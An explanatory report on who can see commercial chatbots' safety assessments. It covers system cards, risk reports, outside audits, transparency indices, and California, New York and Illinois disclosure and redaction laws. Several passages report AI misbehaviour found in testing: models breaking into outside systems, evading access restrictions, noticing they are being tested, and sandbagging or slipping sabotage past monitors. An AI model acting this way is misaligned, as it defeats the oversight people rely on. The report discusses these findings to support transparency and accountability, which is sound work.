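# Who gets to see the safety assessments of commercial chatbots: published evaluations, outside audits, user reports and trade secrecy

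## What is a safety assessment of a chatbot, and who might want to see it?

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. A safety assessment of a chatbot is any organised judgement of how it, or the AI model behind it, could cause harm. It can be a single test result or a report of nearly two hundred pages. The companies that sell chatbots produce most of these assessments. They publish some of what they learn, show more of it to some governments and hired outsiders, and keep the rest to themselves. People exposed to the risks often want to see more, and the companies have reasons for refusing.

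### From training to release

A chatbot is built around a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called "weights", and code that uses them to produce text a word or part of a word at a time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a help page for users, gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model completes it more or less at random. Training adjusts the weights over millions of sentences until the predictions are good. Some randomness remains because "right", "around" and "back" would all fit, so the same question can get different answers. This makes the model harder to test, because one harmless answer is weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

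The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes between a model and a system. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Such a system may include a filter that blocks harmful requests or replies, so testing the model alone can give different results from testing the finished product. A reader who sees only the score needs to know which one the company tested.

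The same experts divide development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data. They then "pre-train" the model on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In "post-training" they refine its behaviour with worked examples, human feedback and automatically checked answers, alternating this with tests until the model meets their specification. They then build the model into a system, deploy it, and continue to monitor and update it. A company can deploy the system to its own staff before a public release or instead of one.

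Most of the testing along the way is either evaluation or red teaming. An evaluation is a defined test of what a model can do or how it behaves, with a recorded result. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), a submission to a US government agency, described red teaming as useful for risks that nobody could yet measure, and evaluations as a way to compare versions of a model.

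Companies test their models at every stage, or at least plan to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of company policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes testing during training, before deployment and after it. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The one Anthropic issued for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 has headings for behaviour during training, a check before internal deployment and reports from pilot use. Outsiders sometimes test models during training too. In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that outside red teamers had worked for several months with snapshots of its 2024 model GPT-4o from different points in its training.

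Tests before deployment miss some problems. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that in July 2026 OpenAI had paused internal use of a model built for very long tasks, after monitoring showed behaviour that earlier tests had not caught. Sheahan (2026) argued in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, on OpenAI's alignment blog, that other failures appear only in public use, when a model receives the full range of requests people make. Companies also keep changing models after release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which collects its system cards, lists separate addenda for the October 2026 updates to its GPT-6 models. An assessment therefore describes a model only as it was when tested, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an outside check that was accurate when made can mislead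 within days or weeks.

### One test and the papers it leaves behind

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help a person with modest scientific training through the hard steps of making a biological weapon. Its staff write 100 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong and ask the model each one ten times. This test and its numbers are invented, but companies do produce the kinds of documents described below.

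The assessment first produces 1,000 transcripts. Each contains the question, the answer, a log of any tools the model used and often the model's written reasoning. This record is complete but nearly unusable, because few people could read it all and only a specialist could tell a dangerous answer from a plausible wrong one. Outsiders still ask for transcripts when something has gone wrong. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. US lawmakers asked in a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar whether there were any others, what instructions the models had received and what their reasoning traces showed.

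Graders, who may be experts or another AI model, then mark the answers, and one line summarises the 1,000 transcripts: 61 per cent correct, give or take eight points, against 55 per cent for human specialists. This summary omits the reason for each mark. A refusal and an ignorant answer both score zero, although they mean very different things for safety, since rewording the request can sometimes get a user past a refusal but not past the model's ignorance. The summary also leaves out whether the model remarked in its reasoning that this looked like a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often than before, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed.

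Two proposals for better reporting would recover some of this. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for chemical and biological tests, a company would state how many questions it used and how it chose them, how it settled disagreements between graders, which version of the model it tested, how it tried to draw out the model's best performance, and how humans did on the same test. It would also include a sample transcript with any dangerous parts removed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) focuses more on information that reports omit. Its checklist covers unreported tests of earlier versions, differences between the tested and released models, and which audiences received the results at each stage.

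The third document is an internal risk report, the company's overall argument about the danger its models pose at a given time. It combines the 61 per cent with other test results and an account of the safeguards, and might summarise them by saying that the model outperforms specialists on some laboratory questions, but filters and account checks make misuse unlikely. This gives readers an interpretation, which most of them need, but it tends to leave out the spread of the evidence and any disagreement among the people who produced it.

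METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating scientific research. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 per cent, and five of the 16 first answered something else. Anthropic went back to the five and then wrote in its risk report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It judged the sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. The sentence made thin evidence look firmer than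 it was, though METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

Fourth, the company prepares a version for a regulator or an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a safety framework, meaning a company's standing policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. It sets several levels of access to the company's risk reports. At least 200 employees receive the full final report, and other staff with regular clearance receive it with minimal redactions (information removed before release). For outside reviewers, the company removes only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights. Even so, a reviewer mostly sees a description of the evidence, and less of the evidence itself. In the survey case, METR received the list of questions but only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

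The public version has larger gaps. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) removed passages that it thought would aid misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information, after showing them to METR and its own technical staff. The contents page of Anthropic's first full Risk Report, from February 2026, has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted". Anthropic's policy commits it to disclosing the existence of every redaction in the public version.

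The last kind of assessment is the paragraph in the system card. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages and revealed an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. The company had also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from a model's own misbehaviour. The system card that Anthropic published the next month for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers that change in two sentences, which say the risk is now "low rather than very low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. They leave out that senior people inside Anthropic had argued both for and against the change. That disagreement came out in a review that Anthropic had Claude write, which The Next Web described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters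 off*.

The documents do not always appear in this order. Anthropic issues system cards with new models but risk reports every three to six months, so a card may come out before or after the risk report that makes the fuller argument.

### The possible readers

| Reader | What they would do with an assessment |
|---|---|
| The public | Decide how far to trust the companies and what rules to vote for |
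| Users | Decide what to rely on a chatbot for, and when to check its answers |
| Business customers | Judge whether a model is safe enough for the product they build on it |
| Independent researchers | Repeat the tests and look for faults the company missed |
| Hired evaluators | Check the company's claims against evidence |
| Regulators | Decide whether the company has met its legal duties and whether to step in |
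| Courts | Establish what the company knew before someone came to harm |
| Employees | Compare the public account with what they know, and object if the two differ |

Brundage and colleagues would add insurers and investors, who have to price the risk. Business customers are easy to overlook because one company's customer-service chatbot often runs on another company's model, and the customers using it may not know whose model it is.

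These readers want different kinds of detail. An ordinary user may only have time for a clear paragraph. A researcher who hopes to repeat a test needs the questions and the grading rules, and a court will care about dated internal documents not written for publication. Hired evaluators are the group visibly gaining access. They sometimes carry out an audit, an outside party's check of a company's safety claims or practices against evidence or a standard. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding such work, amid questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

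### Three senses of "entitled"

People who argue about whether any of these readers is entitled to see an assessment often mean different things by "assessment", and the answer depends on which meaning they use.

A statute or court order may give someone a legal right to information from the company, which an authority can enforce. Such statutes are new for AI models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts how the companies' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Such laws typically apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, and each law sets its own threshold. The right to information may belong only to a regulator, leaving the public with nothing to read.

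A permission in a contract is narrower, because it covers only what the company agreed to and benefits only the people who signed. METR could read Anthropic's unpublished material because the two had signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Under the same arrangement, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication and could have vetoed it while the process was still a pilot. The review was published without redactions. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely see the terms of such agreements.

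The third sense is a moral claim, which the law may or may not recognise. It rests on people's exposure to these systems. Brundage and colleagues argue that the people most affected have little ability to scrutinise or contest what the systems do. OpenAI accepted something close to this in its 2023 comment, calling it "reasonable for external stakeholders to expect information" about a system's effects and safeguards, but users cannot enforce an expectation. Anthropic's policy is also voluntary. If the company breaks its promise to publish risk reports, readers have good grounds for complaint, but whether they have a legal remedy depends on the law where they live.

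A person can have one kind of claim to see an assessment without having the others. A hired evaluator may read nearly everything under contract without facing any special risk from the product. A user injured by a chatbot's bad advice may have a strong moral claim but no access until a court orders disclosure.

### The usual grounds for withholding

Companies that decline to share an assessment usually cite trade secrets, the danger of helping malicious actors, or personal privacy. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Details of how a company trains its models are a common example. Material that could help malicious actors includes dangerous instructions and descriptions of how to defeat a filter. Privacy concerns apply to people who appear in the record, including users whose conversations a company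 has studied. Anthropic cites all three reasons in its policy, along with legal duties such as export controls and contracts with other firms.

A single page can fall under several of these headings. In the invented test, one transcript might contain a correct answer about handling a pathogen, a prompting method that competitors would want, and the name of the scientist who graded it.

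## What do companies publish about a chatbot's safety, and what do they leave out?

The main public document on a chatbot's safety is its system card, a format that grew out of a proposal for much simpler models. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, suggested that anyone who releases a trained model should attach a "model card", a page or two on what the model is for, what data its makers used and how well it works. They wanted error rates for different groups of people, because a good average can hide failures for some groups. One of their worked examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. A chatbot has no single task whose errors can be counted this way, so developers broadened the format. The system card that OpenAI issued with GPT-4 in March 2023 dealt mostly with misuse, red teaming and safeguards. Companies now also use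 system cards as public evidence that they followed their own safety frameworks and, in some places, to help meet a legal duty to publish.

### One card, read closely

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers a routine update to ChatGPT. OpenAI published it on 7 October 2026, the day the larger model, Sol, began rolling out to paying users and the day before the smaller one, Luna, began rolling out to free users. Its headings include training data, replies to difficult requests (with separate tests for users under 18), images, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, mental health and factual errors, including errors that users had flagged. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page. The "Alignment" tests check whether the model obeys restrictions, heeds warnings and is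 honest with users, for instance when its search tool is broken.

华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a Chinese news story about the release, puts one number from the card's 24 pages near the top of the article. It comes from a test of whether the model lets a teenager become too emotionally dependent on it. The previous Luna scored 0.927 and the new one 0.734. If the score is the share of graded replies that kept to OpenAI's policy, as in its other tests of this kind, about 7 replies in 100 broke the policy before the update and about 27 in 100 after it. Both new models also did significantly worse with under-18s on sexual content and age-restricted material. On the standard self-harm test for adults, Sol's score fell from 0.934 to 0.896.

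*GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for an August update, had introduced the under-18 tests two months earlier. OpenAI built them from some of the hardest real conversations it had, including ones in which the user was trying to get a bad answer. In August it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, since that is how most people use ChatGPT. For its general safety tests, it chose cases that existing models handled badly and switched off the product's outer filters to see how the model behaves by itself. Some of the October scores also leave out protections that the finished product has. The scores therefore don't show that a teenager on ChatGPT gets a bad reply 27 times in 100, and OpenAI warns readers against that inference.

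According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI says the scores fell because the new models are more willing to answer informational questions on sensitive subjects. Human reviewers found that most of the offending replies were not severe, and an extra classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) screens what minors see. The explanation has some merit, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so a more useful model can score lower. But it seems to fit gore or sexual content better than emotional reliance, where the problem is usually more how the model talks to a lonely teenager than what facts it supplies.

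When OpenAI described the under-18 tests in August, it left out details an outsider would need to check them. It named the categories and the source of the conversations, but it did not say how many conversations there were or who or what graded the replies, and it included no sample. OpenAI has reasonable grounds for withholding the conversations, since they derive from real users' chats and published tests soon turn up in training data. Neither reason prevents it from publishing the number of conversations or how often two graders agreed.

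The August card also gives less evidence for its live results than for its test results. It includes a table of scores for simulated long conversations about self-harm, in which the updated Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced. OpenAI added that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments, meaning trials with real users. It gave no figures for these trials, although their results are closer to what a parent or a doctor would want to know.

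Readers can check some published results for themselves. HealthBench Professional tests answers to clinicians' questions. Graders tend to reward long answers because these are more likely to include something that earns a point, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Between August and October, Luna's average answer grew from 2,920 to 5,289 characters, and its raw score rose from 46.8 to 57.8. After the deduction, the rise was from 44.1 to 48.2. Readers can tell that longer answers accounted for most of the 11-point raw increase only because OpenAI published both scores and the deduction rule.

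OpenAI itself doubts what one of its published tests measured. When the models met an access restriction, Sol found a way round it in 28 per cent of cases and Luna in 15.9 per cent, both better than their predecessors. But OpenAI warned that the models increasingly notice they are being tested. They sometimes cite the artificial setting to justify breaking a rule, and most often they mistake the exercise for a prompt-injection test and treat the genuine restriction as the attack. Sol's true rate in ordinary work could be lower than 28 per cent if it breaks rules mainly because it thinks nothing is at stake, or higher if it behaves well in other runs because it suspects someone is watching. Publishing more transcripts would help outsiders debate this but would not settle it.

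### Cards change after publication

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the company's most capable model at the time, came out on 3 September, and OpenAI revised it several times that month. On 9 September it expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same day it removed a chart about how often models reason about their own grading, "to reduce confusion", and added examples. On 22 September it corrected health scores that were wrong because a test had been misconfigured. A journalist who wrote about the card in its first week would have seen the uncorrected scores. OpenAI lists these changes in a dated log at the top of the card, which is much better than editing silently, but it describes the deleted chart without reproducing it.

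The tests change too. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests from the Astra card because recent models score close to the maximum on them. That is sensible, since a test that every model passes provides little information, but it makes it hard to follow one measure from card to card. OpenAI also cautions that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and test questions change. To allow some comparison, it retests a few older models for each card. Readers can therefore compare a new model fairly with the last one or two, but they learn very little about whether ChatGPT is safer than it was two years ago.

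OpenAI launched a Safety Evaluations Hub after critics accused it of neglecting safety, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The company explained that system cards describe a model at launch, while the hub would share results on an ongoing basis. The present Deployment Safety Hub, however, consists mostly of system cards and addenda. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, documents a separately named model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Readers who want to know about Terra have to read the addendum alongside the parent card, which has its own appendices and corrections.

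Companies sometimes publish unfavorable results in their cards. In the Astra card, OpenAI reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. In tests where researchers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past them. The finding is awkward for OpenAI, which relies partly on such monitoring, and outsiders would not have known to ask for it.

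### Long cards, short cards and late ones

Anthropic's cards tend to be the longest. Its May 2025 card for Claude 4 had about 120 pages. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, called OpenAI's card for that model "a light read" and complained that it left out much of what Anthropic includes. OpenAI publishes fuller cards for its big launches than for its updates. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has sections on how the company used the models internally, on their biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and on who might misuse them and how.

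Some models have reached the public before their cards, or without one. The clearest cases date from 2025. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published a card of about six pages some three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. Google's and OpenAI's explanations rely on terms, "experimental" and "frontier", that each company defines for itself. People used the experimental Gemini as they would a finished model, and a model that does not advance the frontier can still give dangerous advice.

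A company can also document one model in a family and not the others. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades the summaries that companies publish of their training data. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* gives OpenAI's summary for that model one C+ and one D+, and notes that the lab could find no equivalent for the larger GPT-5.6 Sol or for Terra. These summaries describe training data and contain no safety test results.

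### What a close comparison of three reports found

The length of a model card is a poor guide to how much a reader can check. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. For every chemical and biological benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) in the cards, they marked each applicable criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Usually two of the three scored a benchmark separately, then all three met to settle differences, occasionally by majority vote. They invited the companies' safety teams to dispute the results and considered the replies before finalising the scores. McCaslin had led the writing of STREAM, so the scorers were not neutral on whether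 its criteria matter, but they published their reasons for each mark.

OpenAI's card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its best-documented benchmark. Anthropic's much longer card met 11 of 23 on its best, and Google's met 5 of 19. At least one of the three companies met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, including eight in full, but none met the other seven. None of the cards contained a sample question, a full account of how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or a concrete statement of what result would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission seems the most serious, because without that statement a company can look at almost any score and decide afterwards that the risk is acceptable.

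Missing details of this kind can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which looks like no progress. In that version of the test, the models had to pick one right answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models under its recommended, harder rule, which requires a model to find every right answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. Scores on the easier version had probably hit a ceiling. OpenAI wasn't concealing anything, since it mentioned which version it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 card came out. But few readers would have known how the choice of version affected the result.

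Google's omission of human experts' scores matters more. Its chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed on each test. Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with the experts' scores. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the human scores for the virology test came from a harder version. Readers of Google's chart would see steady product improvement, but not that the model answers laboratory questions about as well as people who work in laboratories.

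These three cards are from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and reporting has changed since. In the August 2026 card, OpenAI stated that the virology test had 350 questions, that PhD-level virologists had written and reviewed them, and that a model got credit only for choosing every true statement and no false one, the scoring method SecureBio prefers. It also reported that both models scored above the company's own warning levels on three of its four tests of help to novices. It is hard to say whether STREAM caused any of this, but the same card reports its under-18 tests, which STREAM does not cover, very differently.

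### What the company scorecards measure

Other projects score whole companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), has about 100 indicators, each covering whether a developer discloses a particular piece of information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 round, shows how strict the scoring is. One indicator covers the five largest sources of licensed training data, and OpenAI got zero because it disclosed nothing. Another covers whether users are told, for instance through a pop-up, that their chats help to train the model.

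The average score in the index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Some of the fall in 2025 is real, but some probably reflects that round's harder indicators and newly added companies, so the three averages are not directly comparable. Developers could dispute their scores before publication, and most did in the first round. A large part of the index covers data, computing power and the effects of use, so a company could gain many points without disclosing anything new about how its chatbot responds to a suicidal user.

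The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) aims to grade what companies do as well as what they disclose. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. For the summer 2026 round, it gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators. It used public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in six areas, and each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

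| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

Every company did better on sharing information than on assessing risk, except Meta, which did equally well on both. xAI lost marks for "gaping holes" in its evaluations, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and for having no procedure for deciding about release when a model crossed a threshold. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba lost marks for having no published safety framework, which leaves readers with no stated standard for judging the companies' test results. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because it had published a more detailed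 framework.

Some objections to the index are fair. Its ten indicators for information sharing include whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence. A company that publishes every test result but opposes such a ban loses credit over a disagreement about policy. In 2025, Google DeepMind objected to an earlier round, complaining that assessments like this one did not take account of all its safety work. That is bound to be true of any grade based mostly on public documents. The company could publish the rest, although it may have good reason to withhold some of it.

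None of these scores measures how safe a chatbot is. A company earns credit under STREAM for explaining a test properly, whatever the result. OpenAI would earn the same credit for reporting that Sol evades restrictions in 28 per cent of cases as for reporting 2 per cent, and a company with an excellent model would score badly if it disclosed little. The Future of Life Institute's index comes closer to measuring safety, since one of its six areas includes safety benchmark results and a record of incidents, but the panel combines these with judgements on governance, military contracts and long-term strategy. A high mark for disclosure does give outsiders a better chance of finding out that something is wrong.

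Publishing test results can also bring a company bad press. The fall in Luna's score for emotional reliance made news because OpenAI had measured and published it. A competitor that ran no such test, or didn't publish the results, avoided that coverage.

### Error rates that outsiders can use: the child-safety classifier

In November 2026 OpenAI published a card that looks much more like the 2019 proposal. It accompanies an image classifier that estimates whether a picture is child sexual abuse material. The older method compares an uploaded image with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so it misses new ones. The classifier plugs into a free moderation tool from ROOST, a nonprofit. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations that apply and can show that they have a way to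 review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The card's readers will therefore run the system themselves and must decide how far to rely on it.

OpenAI's (2026) model card has sections on performance across demographic groups, known limitations and how to build the classifier into a larger safety system. The most important figure is for abuse images tagged as showing Black children. The main signal caught 61.3 per cent of these, against 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups in the test, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*.

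A website that knows this can change which images it sends to human reviewers. The classifier gives each image a score, and the site chooses the score at which a person reviews the image. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also sends reviewers more innocent pictures, so the right setting depends on how much the classifier misses and how many reviewers the site has. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* had argued before the release that a team that knows where its classifier is weak can send that kind of content to people instead. This is difficult with race, because a site can hardly sort its uploads by the apparent race of the children in them, and probably should not try. A more practical response is probably to lower the threshold for all images and not treat a low score as proof that an image is harmless.

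The figure holds for the real world only if the test images resemble those that websites receive, and American racial categories are a crude stand-in for what a camera records. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on case material that the National Center keeps under strict control, so hardly anyone can repeat the test. Rodriguez and colleagues know of no other maker that publishes a card, so nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better or worse. They attribute this reluctance partly to fear of criticism and legal liability. Based on research into other image filters, they also expect similar gaps in rival classifiers. If they are right, OpenAI looks worst on this measure mainly because it is the only company that has published a number.

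Two of the five authors who offer this praise have a stake in the matter. Mitchell led the 2019 proposal, and Camille François helped found ROOST. But the detection rates come from OpenAI's own card, and a company has little reason to invent a result that makes its product look unfair to Black children.

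## What must companies publish under American law, and what may they withhold?

Companies choose to publish most of what is in their system cards. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the rest is required by state laws. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies that train the most capable models to publish some of their safety work. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 reuse much of SB 53's wording and take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws deal with catastrophes, so they leave out most of the harm a chatbot could do to its user. Another California law, SB 243, covers a little of that harm.

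### Which companies and risks the laws cover

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)*, 2025). Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

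Governor Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it was not specific enough. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same two thresholds, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

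The first threshold is based on computing power, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power could fall below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions.

Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Bad medical advice does not qualify, no matter how many people separately follow it, and neither does a teenager's emotional dependence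 on a chatbot. OpenAI could have left Luna's poor score on that test out of its October card and still complied with the law.

### What goes on the website and what goes to the state

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including its risk thresholds, its use of outside evaluators and the dangers of using its own models internally. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification. California and Illinois require the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which may turn out to be slightly stricter.

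Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement.

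None of the acts defines "summary", so a company can leave out the details that Reed and colleagues found missing from the 2025 cards, such as a sample question. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", which seems fair on this point.

A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Large developers instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the company can choose the alternative schedule itself, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

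| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework due | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; incidents also go to the attorney general |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
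| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| First state report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Only large developers face these penalties, which cover failing to publish or report, making false statements and breaking their own frameworks. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish the basic report, but none of the acts sets a civil penalty for failing to do so. Even for a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

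The ban on false statements may matter more than the duty to publish, because it also covers statements companies make voluntarily. Companies must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Anthropic's inaccurate sentence about its staff survey probably would not break this rule, since METR agreed with the conclusion the sentence supported.

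### How redaction works

The three acts have almost identical redaction clauses. When a company publishes a document that one of the acts requires, it may remove material as necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It decides what to remove without needing anyone's approval. In the published version, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the full text for five years.

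The statutes list somewhat fewer grounds for redaction than the companies' own policies. Anthropic's policy, for example, also mentions contracts with other firms. Under the statutes, a contract would not justify a redaction unless the material was also a trade secret or fell under another permitted ground. Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits are not grounds either.

No act creates a procedure for challenging a redaction. A reader who suspects an improper one can complain to the state attorney general, who could sue the company for failing to publish a "compliant document" and would presumably obtain the full text during the case. The reader can't bring that case, because New York and Illinois expressly create no private right to sue, and California reserves the action for penalties to its attorney general.

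### Could trade-secret claims empty these laws?

Two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, warned in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025) that trade secrecy could limit what companies disclose. He was writing about the bills then before legislatures in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. He explained that model weights qualify as trade secrets, but so might a testing method, knowledge of what doesn't work, or the bare fact that a company has achieved some capability.

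Even an honest company could therefore redact what readers most need. Hattingh imagines a developer with an efficient new testing procedure that competitors could copy if they knew its basic idea. The developer could redact the whole procedure and still comply fully. A less honest company could redact material that is only arguably a trade secret, because usually only a court can settle whether it qualifies, and the redaction stands until someone challenges it.

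He proposed that trade secrecy no longer justify a redaction if the public needs the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. Companies would also send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could contest them after hearing the company's side. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already let the government challenge trade secrecy claims.

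None of the three final acts includes either change. New York's amended act is worse on one point than the draft Hattingh read, because it no longer allows the attorney general and the state's homeland security division to request the unredacted document. However, the Department of Financial Services can make further rules, and the act specifically suggests that these might require companies to send it their frameworks. Illinois partly met his concern by giving auditors the full text.

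The final acts also require so little detail that a company may rarely need to redact anything. It can simply leave a testing method out of its summary. Because that is not a redaction, the company doesn't have to describe what is missing or justify leaving it out. Hattingh acknowledged that developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include. In the laws as passed, this freedom looks like a bigger gap than the one he set out to close, and his two changes would do little about it.

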